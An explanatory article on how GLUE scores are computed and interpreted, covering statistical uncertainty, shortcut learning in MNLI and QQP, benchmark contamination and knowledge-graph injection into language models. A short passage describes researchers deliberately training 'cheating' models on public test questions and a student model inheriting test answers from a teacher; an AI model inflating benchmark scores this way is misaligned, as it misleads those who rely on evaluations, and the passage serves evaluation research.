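# Shortcut learning and inflated GLUE scores: what happens when language models are given extra knowledge

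## How GLUE is scored, and what shortcuts and injected knowledge are

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a collection of nine English-language tests for language models. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from existing datasets and set up a public leaderboard. Developers usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. Some research groups also give the model facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts or entities. These models often score higher on GLUE than the same models without the facts, but researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean.

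*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from RTE, one of GLUE's nine tasks. The first sentence, called the premise, reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, died of lung cancer at 44. The second, called the hypothesis, is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The model has to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The right answer is no, because a report of Dana Reeve's death doesn't tell us whether her husband had an accident. But a program could also get this answer without understanding either sentence, by answering no whenever the hypothesis contains a noun that the premise lacks, in this case "accident." If a model gains two points on GLUE when it is given extra facts, the gain could mean that it understands more, or only that it has found more rules of this kind.

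### The nine tasks and the average

The table gives the number of items in each development set, the labelled items that developers hold back from training to check a model. The sizes come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They matter because many papers report development scores. Papers do this because the test labels are not public and the GLUE website accepts only two submissions a day from each user.

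| Task | What the model has to decide | Metric | Development items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | Matthews correlation | 1,043 |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive or negative? | Accuracy | 872 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 408 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1,500 |
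| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | Accuracy and F1 | 40,430 |
| MNLI | Does the premise imply the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched |
| QNLI | Does the Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 5,463 |
| RTE | Does the premise imply the hypothesis? | Accuracy | 277 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | Accuracy | 71 |

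Accuracy is the share of right answers. F1 combines the share of pairs labeled equivalent that really are equivalent with the share of equivalent pairs that the model finds. The Matthews correlation runs from –1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and suits tasks where one answer is much more common than the other. For STS-B, the two correlations measure how closely the model's similarity ratings follow human ones. MNLI's matched items come from the same genres as its training examples, and its mismatched items come from other genres.

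The GLUE score is the average of the nine task scores, times 100. If a task has two metrics, the website averages them first. The best baseline model at launch scored 33.6 on CoLA and 90.4 on SST-2, and its nine scores averaged 70.0. Every task has equal weight, even though WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 390,965. Accuracy is half of the QQP score, so counting only the effect on accuracy, it takes about 5,400 more right answers on QQP to raise the GLUE score as much as one more right answer on WNLI.

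Some WNLI hypotheses appear in both the training and development sets with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training examples gets those development items wrong. One baseline of Wang and colleagues scored 9.9 percent on the development set, far below guessing. On the test set, no baseline beat the 65.1 percent that comes from always giving the more common answer. Some developers, including those of Google's 2018 model BERT, have therefore left WNLI out, so a "GLUE average" may cover different tasks in different papers.

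### How quickly models passed the human baseline

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. For each task, they gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then collected five answers to each of up to 500 test items. The majority answers earned a GLUE score of 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and by early July, a little over a year after GLUE appeared, a model had reached 88.4.

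The human score is a low estimate of what people can do, as Nangia and Bowman stress. On QQP, BERT beat the crowdworkers by 12.6 points of F1. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched QQP's labels, so some of BERT's lead probably comes from having learned how that dataset tends to be labelled. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 overall and BERT 83.5. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more broadly that human baselines on such benchmarks are unreliable.

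GLUE also has a separate diagnostic set of about 1,100 sentence pairs, which does not count towards the average. Experts wrote the pairs to cover particular phenomena such as double negation. People scored 0.80 on this set, where 1 is perfect. In mid-2019, when models had already passed the human baseline on the main score, they scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set. This is early evidence that the average can overstate what models understand, though the diagnostic pairs are harder by design and do not represent ordinary text.

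SuperGLUE was created in response. Its eight tasks include RTE and a reworked version of the material behind WNLI, along with question answering and longer passages. Wang and colleagues wrote in the SuperGLUE paper that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, yet both benchmarks kept their standing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat them as general markers of progress in language understanding.

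Ranking models by their average score over a few tasks is unreliable, because the order can depend on which tasks are included. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models on every combination of the SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first.

GLUE stopped separating the leading models long ago. Its remaining use is in research on fine-tuning, where smaller models and modest budgets are the norm. For example, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) used it in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* to study how much chance affects training results. Much of the work on injected knowledge uses models of the same size and age, so GLUE still matters for judging it.

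### How to read a gain

A development set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( *p*(1 – *p*) / *n* )

and the true accuracy usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. Suppose a model gets 46 of the 71 WNLI items right, or 64.8 percent. The standard error is √(0.648 × 0.352 / 71), which is 5.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 54 to 76. It includes the 56.3 percent that a program would get by always choosing the more common label. On MNLI's 9,815 matched items, a model with 87 percent has a standard error of 0.34 points and an interval of about two-thirds of a point either way. A one-point difference is worth a look on MNLI and means nothing on WNLI.

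For small sets, even this formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 items, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails at the extremes, where a model with 71 right answers out of 71 would have a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which remains sensible in such cases, or a Bayesian equivalent. The formula also treats items as independent, but some share a source text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for such clusters can more than triple the standard error on some tests. It advises researchers to report the standard error and the number of questions with each score.

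Comparing two models on the same items requires a paired test. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. If *b* is the number that only the new model gets right and *c* the number that only the old one does, the statistic is (*b* – *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5 percent level. If *b* is 7 and *c* is 3 on WNLI, the new model's score is 5.6 points higher, but the statistic is only 1.6. On MNLI, a *b* of 400 and a *c* of 302 give a statistic of 13.7, even though the score is only one point higher.

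In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to GLUE. For each test set, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that an experiment would detect 80% of the time, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| Test set | Smallest gain reliably detected (points) | Average gain claimed (points) |
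|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.67 | 0.97 |

On the first three sets, typical claimed gains are well below the smallest gain the test could establish. RTE looks safer, but its figure is for the 3,000 test items. Many papers use the 277 development items, where the threshold would be roughly 4 points because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*. Card and colleagues also warn that gains that reach significance on a small set tend to exaggerate the true difference.

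Chance also affects scores during training. Fine-tuning adds a new final layer with random starting values and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. Their best run on RTE scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model. Their best run on MRPC beat the published scores of newer and stronger models. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 0.3 on SST-2, which has far more training data. Some of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which scored about the same as always giving the more common answer.

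More recent models still have this problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation on RTE was 0.47 points in their GLUE experiments and 18.22 in their SuperGLUE experiments, although both benchmarks draw RTE from the same source. The two sets of experiments used different training settings, and a standard deviation of 18.22 suggests that some runs failed. Even in the more stable GLUE experiments, two runs that differed only in their seed gave different answers to about 7 percent of the RTE development items, or about 20 of 277.

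Training the same model several hundred times and reporting the best run can therefore raise its RTE score by seven points. Papers on injected knowledge often compare a carefully tuned new model with the old model's published score. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs for both models and reports the averages. However, using more seeds does not reduce the sampling error due to the development set's limited size.

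### Shortcuts, contamination and manipulation

A gain can pass all of these checks and still be little evidence of understanding. Statistical tests establish that a model would score higher on other items of the same kind, but not how it does so.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with the right answer in one dataset but not in the task in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a pattern, like the rule about unfamiliar nouns in the Reeve example. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than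 random guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues use this to separate shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. A model with a shortcut does well on both, and fails only on an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source or construction. The network could not have learned from the star pictures that shape was what mattered. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, since all of it can have the same bias.

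The central difficulty with GLUE scores is that most test and development items come from the same collection process as the training items, so a shortcut that works on the training items will usually work on the others. MNLI's mismatched set takes its premises from different genres, but crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions.

Contamination is a different fault, in which test items or their answers end up in the training data. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, cite a review by Balloccu and colleagues in which about 42 percent of the papers examined had inadvertently exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their own experiment shows that contamination can also be indirect. They trained a "teacher" model on the answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and then trained a small "student" model to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated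 medical questions. The student never saw GPQA but scored 73.9 percent on it, compared with 25.8 percent for the same small model with ordinary training. Mansurov and colleagues did this on purpose, but a developer who doesn't know what a teacher model was trained on could do it by accident.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) built "cheating" models to test how much deliberate manipulation can inflate benchmark scores. They trained a small model directly on the public test questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam within the HELM benchmark. It scored 89.7 percent on MMLU, above every leading model then on the leaderboard, but under 3 percent on each of the nine other tests.

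New questions written in the same way as the old ones will expose a model that has memorised the answers, but they will not lower the score of a model that relies on a shortcut. Writers on injected knowledge sometimes call both problems "gaming" the benchmark, meaning that the score overstates the model's ability. They usually use the word for an unintended result of training, not deliberate cheating.

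### Knowledge graphs and injection

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (guitar, is a, musical instrument) or (Dana Reeve, spouse, Christopher Reeve). Three graphs recur in this research. ConceptNet covers everyday concepts, WordNet covers the senses of English words and the relations between them, and Wikidata covers people, places and other named things.

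To use a graph, a system first identifies which entries a text refers to, a step called entity linking. The string "Reeve" might refer to Christopher Reeve, Dana Reeve or a medieval English official, and the linker uses the context to pick one. The system then looks up triples that involve the chosen entries and passes some of them to the model. Knowledge injection means giving a language model facts from an outside source along with the text. Some methods write the triples out as words, and others convert them into lists of numbers that the model combines with its own.

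An ordinary model computes *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the text and *y* is the answer. A model with injected knowledge computes *y* = *f*(*x*, *k*), where *k* is the added knowledge. When the system looks up facts for each item, *k* depends on the text: *k* = *g*(*x*, *G*), where *G* is the graph and *g* is the linking and lookup.

For the Reeve item, *g* might return the true fact that a riding accident paralysed Christopher Reeve in 1995. A model that relies on this fact will answer that he had an accident and get the item wrong, because the task is to judge only what the premise implies. Relevant knowledge can thus lower a score. The lookup can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to what the facts mean. For example, if the number of triples it finds connecting the premise with the hypothesis happens to correlate with the label in the training data, the model can learn this new spurious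 correlation.

The source of the facts can also overlap with the test. WiC, a SuperGLUE task about word senses, takes some of its sentences from WordNet, so a method that injects WordNet's example sentences along with its relations could also inject test material. Injection usually adds parameters or training steps too, which may raise a score regardless of what the triples contain. The difference in accuracy between *f*(*x*, *k*) and *f*(*x*) includes all of these effects.

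## The view that GLUE scores rest largely on shortcuts

Many researchers hold that a large part of models' GLUE scores comes from accidental patterns that people introduced when they built the datasets. The evidence is strongest for MNLI and QQP, the two largest tasks, and thin for several of the others. If these researchers are right, part of the baseline model's high score already comes from these patterns before anyone adds extra knowledge.

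### Answering without the premise

In MNLI, the task is to judge how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to find the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on only the hypotheses and their labels. It labeled 53.9 percent of MNLI's matched test items correctly, compared with 35.4 percent for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are photo captions, it reached 67.0 percent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found much the same with a neural network, which scored 55.5 percent on MNLI's matched development items and 69.0 percent on SNLI.

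Some of those right answers are due to chance. If the classifier identifies the correct label for a share *c* of the items and picks at random among the three labels for the rest, then *c* + (1 – *c*)/3 = 0.539, so *c* is about 0.31. By this rough estimate, the wording of the hypothesis reveals the label for nearly a third of MNLI items.

The giveaways come from the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, they had to write one sentence that it implies (entailment), one that it rules out (contradiction) and one that it leaves open (neutral). Gururangan and colleagues think that many workers used simple strategies. To contradict the premise, they negated something, so "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis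 adds that she does it to provide for her family. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one. SNLI's instructions may have suggested this, since their sample item turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

Not every dataset has this fault. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on six of them their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On DPR, a set of pronoun items with the same design as WNLI, it only matched that baseline, at 49.95 percent. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), a word-based classifier scored 47.7 percent on RTE, which is below chance. So MNLI is the only one of GLUE's inference tasks with clear evidence of a hypothesis-only shortcut.

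### How far one word can go

In an invented example of how such a rule works, a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and 400 of the 3,000 contain "not".

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 40 | 60 | 300 | 400 |
| Without "not" | 960 | 940 | 700 | 2,600 |

Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word *w* points to a label *l* by

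*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

which here gives 300/400, or 0.75, for "not" and contradiction. Take a program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" and "entailment" otherwise. It gets 300 + 960 = 1,260 items right, or 42.0 percent, against 33.3 for a program that always gives the same answer.

A second word raises the score further. Suppose "because" occurs in 240 of the hypotheses without "not", of which 200 are neutral, 20 entailments and 20 contradictions. If the program answers "neutral" for these, it gets 300 + 200 + 940 = 1,440 right, or 48.0 percent, still without reading any of the premises.

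Suppose other writers produce a test set in which they use "not" equally often under each label, say 120 times. The same one-word program now gets 120 + 880 = 1,000 of 3,000 right, or 33.3 percent, and loses its whole advantage.

Real cues are weaker than these. In MNLI, none of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in more than 7.6 percent of them. A classifier that reaches 54 percent accuracy has to combine many weak cues, so the problem is hard to fix by removing a few words.

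### Word overlap and HANS

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut, such as assuming that a premise implies any sentence that reuses its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for this called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, but the premise implies it in only half. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84 percent, and then ran it on HANS without further training.

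| The assumption | A pair for which it fails | BERT when it holds | BERT when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A premise implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| A premise implies any unbroken stretch of itself | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A premise implies any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

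Random guessing would score 50 percent in every cell of the last two columns. BERT predicted "entailment" almost regardless of what the sentences meant. It got 39 percent of one type of pair with "and" right, but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they don't make BERT's mistakes. Crowdworkers scored 76 percent overall, 75 percent on pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis and 77 percent on the others. Three linguists scored 97 percent.

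Later work has repeated the result for ordinarily trained models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a study of adding diagrams of sentence meaning to the input, reports that its baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7 percent of HANS, so they got at most 10.6 percent of the non-implied pairs right. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6 ± 0.2 percent on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8 percent on the non-implied overlap pairs. Training runs with nearly identical MNLI scores can therefore differ considerably in how far they follow the overlap rule.

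HANS is better evidence of what BERT learned than of where its MNLI score came from. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 MNLI training items, out of 392,702 (0.6 percent), whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so the strict rule can explain almost none of an 84 percent score. A looser rule, that entailment is more likely when the sentences share more words, could explain more. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 15 surface measurements, such as the number of shared words and the difference in length. It scored 44.9 percent on MNLI's matched items, about nine points better than always guessing the most common label but well below classifiers that see only the hypothesis.

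### Paraphrases and recurring questions

The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the words they share are often enough to tell. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 pairs consist of two questions with exactly the same words, and 80 percent of those are paraphrases, so a model gets few examples from which to learn that word order matters. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, created more such examples by swapping words within a sentence, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

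BERT scored 90.5 percent on QQP after training on it, but 33.5 percent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Paraphrases make up about 31 percent of those pairs, so a program that always answered "same" would have done about as well. When the training data also included 12,000 PAWS pairs, BERT reached 85.0 percent on PAWS and still scored 90.5 on QQP, so its QQP score did not show whether it could tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS. A much simpler model that ignores word order scored 83.2 percent on QQP and learned almost nothing from the extra pairs.

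QQP labels can also often be predicted without reading the questions. In their work on selection bias, Zhang and colleagues discarded the text and kept three counts for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. A classifier that used only these counts labelled 79.6 percent of a balanced test set correctly. In earlier work, an LSTM, a neural network that reads the questions word by word, had scored 82.6 percent.

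The counts help predict which pairs are duplicates because of how Quora assembled the data. Its first sample contained too many duplicates, so Quora added pairs of related questions that differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these added questions rarely recur in the data. If so, two questions that both appear often are probably duplicates, and a pair in which one is common and the other rare probably is not.

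A model that reads one pair at a time can't count recurrences across the dataset, but it can learn which questions appeared often in training. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself, so that every pair was a duplicate by definition. The LSTM still tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once, and it classified about a tenth of all the pairs as non-duplicates. Reweighting the test items to cancel out the recurrence pattern lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 84.0 to 78.8 percent, which suggests that its score was inflated by roughly five points. This estimate is imprecise because the largest weight was thousands of times the smallest, so a few items could sway the result. The study also split the Quora data differently from GLUE.

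The same counts were useless on MNLI and on MRPC, GLUE's other paraphrase task. But other surface features did help on MRPC: the 15 measurements of shared words and length scored 73.9 percent, compared with 66.5 for always guessing the most common label and 70.6 for an LSTM.

The case is weaker for the remaining tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words from GLUE items to find out which ones models need. Without nouns, RoBERTa lost about four-fifths of its above-chance performance on RTE. Removing words lowered scores most on CoLA, which tests grammar. Models kept most of their performance on SST-2, but a film review can still be clearly negative without its nouns.

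### Why training finds these rules

The training data favour these shortcuts. Of the 2,419 MNLI items that fit the strict overlap rule, 2,158 are labelled "entailment", so the rule is right 89 percent of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

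Simple rules also have a head start. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability it assigns to the right labels. Take the simplest possible model, with one weight for each combination of word and label and every weight at zero. It begins by giving each label a probability of 1/3. With the invented counts above, the first adjustment to the weight that links "not" to contradiction is proportional to

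Σ (*y* – *p*) = 300 – 400 × 1/3 ≈ 167

The sum runs over the 400 hypotheses with "not", *y* is 1 for contradictions and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the model's current probability for contradiction. The corresponding sum for the weight that links "not" to entailment is 40 – 133 = –93. After one step, the model's predictions have already shifted towards the one-word rule.

Models are slower to learn to work out who did what to whom, because this depends on combinations of words and their order in both sentences. By the time a larger network could learn it, *p* is already high on the items that the cue solves. The difference *y* – *p* is then small, so those items do little to push the model toward a better method. That push has to come from the items where the cue fails, which are rare. The usual test set doesn't reveal the problem because such items are rare there too.

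BERT's pretraining should have helped it with subject–object swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite research in which BERT did well on grammatical tests that require it to tell subjects from objects, but it got every such swap in HANS wrong. They attribute this failure more to MNLI than to the model. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100 percent. A later section covers training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts.

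### Bender and Koller's argument from form

A separate objection would apply even if the data had no faults. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form, such as the marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. That intention concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

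In their best-known illustration, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, without ever having seen the things they are about. Then it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it can't connect the words to bears or sticks.

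The argument's weak point is its definition of meaning. A common reply is that much of meaning consists in how words and sentences relate to each other, and text does carry information about that. MNLI tests one such relation, whether one sentence follows from another. If one accepts the definition, however, no GLUE score could count against the argument, since a system might master the patterns of form completely and still lack meaning. Adding facts from a knowledge graph would not help either, because a triple is also just a string of symbols. The argument therefore supports scepticism about the word "understanding", but it doesn't imply that models will fail HANS or PAWS, and it can't be used to estimate how many points of a GLUE score come from shortcuts.

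### Does a model use the cues in its data?

The success of classifiers given only the hypothesis proves that MNLI contains cues, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test for this reliance by dividing the test items into "easy" ones, which their fastText classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading inference models of the time. On MNLI's matched test set, DIIN, the best of the three, scored 87.6 percent on easy items and 64.1 percent on hard ones. ESIM scored 86.2 and 59.3 percent.

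They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That is probably true, but the comparison can't establish how heavily, because the easy items may also be easier to understand. The hard items are the ones where the cues led fastText to a wrong answer, so a model that used only those cues, and used them in the same way, would get almost none of them right. DIIN got nearly two-thirds right, so it must have been using the premise a good deal as well.

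Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, applied the same reasoning to 19 newer benchmarks for large language models. They trained simple classifiers, mostly on single words and word pairs from the questions, and measured agreement with the correct answers by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ – *P*ₑ) / (1 – *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the classifier's accuracy and *P*ₑ the accuracy of random guessing. The hypothesis-only score on MNLI comes to about 0.31 on this scale. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2, and two, on corporate lobbying and spatial inference, exceeded 0.6. So the problem did not end with GLUE.

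The evidence that language models exploit these patterns is much less clear. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on items that the simple classifiers got right and items that the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group, but after correction for multiple comparisons the *p*-values lay between 0.05 and 0.1. Models from Google, Cohere and several others showed little or no difference. The researchers call their findings inconclusive and say that only experiments that manipulate the cues could show whether models exploit them. HANS, PAWS and the self-paired Quora questions do manipulate the cues, so they are stronger evidence than any correlation between cues and labels.

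### Cues that are also evidence

Some cues are legitimate for a model to use. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" is a more general word than "dog", and that a model which never saw such pairs might fail to learn this kind of inference. Poliak and colleagues found that their hypothesis-only model correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient", which is false regardless of the premise. They consider this background knowledge rather than a quirk of the dataset, but add that such items test little inference.

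Word overlap is also a reasonable cue, since two questions that share all their words usually do ask the same thing, on Quora and elsewhere. BERT went wrong by treating such questions as equivalent even when the word order plainly showed that they differed. By contrast, how often Quora's staff included a question has no bearing on what it means, so any accuracy a model gains from recurrence counts is of no use outside the dataset.

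This reply narrows the sceptical view but doesn't refute it. A hypothesis-only score of 54 percent reflects both real regularities of language and the habits of crowdworkers, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

### Do larger models drop the rules?

Most of the results so far concern BERT and older models. Studies from 2025 suggest that the far larger models that followed have only partly overcome such mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two families of open models on sentences that compare things. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the models still often accepted one set of false hypotheses, and the paper names word overlap as a possible reason. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to score lower on inference items about metaphors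 when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. Those sentences were also longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the most direct test, in November 2026, on eight large language models. They deleted all the nouns from a set of items and calculated how much of each model's above-chance performance remained:

*R* = 100 × (*s*₁ – *c*) / (*s*₀ – *c*)

Here *s*₀ is the score on intact items, *s*₁ the score after the deletion and *c* the chance level. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8 percent on intact items and had an *R* of 72, so it still got about 73 percent right with every noun missing. The seven language models that answered directly had *R* values between 36 and 70. Size made little difference for OLMo 3, which had an *R* of 68 with 7 billion parameters and 70 with 32 billion. For six of the seven models, the researchers first corrected for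 a tendency to fall back on one answer when the input is damaged. Without that correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had an *R* of 22 instead of 49.

On ANLI the same seven models retained only 14 to 29 percent. People wrote the hypotheses in this inference dataset to fool a strong model, which leaves less room for obvious cues, but some remain. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that on the second of its three rounds RoBERTa scored 43.3 percent with the premise and 42.6 percent without it. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it retained 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI. Reasoning may reduce the dependence on cues, but this is one model on 400 items per task.

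MNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have remembered its items. To rule this out, the researchers made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives accuracy on the intact cue-free items and the share of performance retained after two kinds of deletion. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI.

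| Model | Accuracy, cue-free | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
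| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

With nouns deleted, every model did better when the items had MNLI's cues and worse when the deletion removed those cues. Memorization can't explain this, since none of the models had seen the items. There were so few items that the standard error of a gap between the two styles is about 8 points, so DeepSeek's 53 against 49 is not informative on its own. The agreement across all eight models is more persuasive, although their results are not independent because they answered the same questions. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had only one volunteer's label.

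So large models can use the shortcuts, but judging by the first column, they seem mostly not to need them. With the sentences intact, they got 93 to 98 percent of the cue-free items right, on average about three points less than on the MNLI-style items. A model that falls back on "not" when half the sentence is missing may well ignore that cue when given the whole sentence.

The split into easy and hard items supports the same conclusion. On MNLI itself, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6 percent on the items that a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right and 87.4 percent on the rest, a gap of about 6 points, compared with more than 23 for DIIN in 2018. Its error rate was still about twice as high on the hard items. The smaller gap may not be due entirely to model size, because the researchers prompted OLMo with instructions instead of fine-tuning it on MNLI's training set, where models pick up the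 crowdworkers' habits. Research on injected knowledge typically fine-tunes models closer in size to BERT and RoBERTa, to which the HANS and PAWS results still apply.

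## The view that added knowledge improves understanding

Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. Supporters of knowledge injection argue that a model trained only on text therefore misses many everyday facts, and that it would draw better inferences and need fewer training examples if it could look them up. Their evidence is weak on GLUE, where the gains are small and hard to attribute to the added facts, but much stronger on test items that researchers built to require a particular fact.

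### What text leaves unsaid

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, give the example of a premise about a lady standing in a wheat field and a hypothesis about a person standing in a corn field. The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but a model can't detect this unless it has learned that wheat and corn are different crops. If the two words never occur together in the training pairs, it has little to learn this from.

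Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, measured how many examples this kind of learning takes. They tested ESIM, an inference model from before BERT, on pairs of contradictory sentences that differ in a single word. ESIM got 40.2 percent right when the training data contained no contradiction with the same two words, 70.6 percent with one to four such examples, and 91.4 percent with five to nine. ESIM could learn the facts, but it needed several examples for each one.

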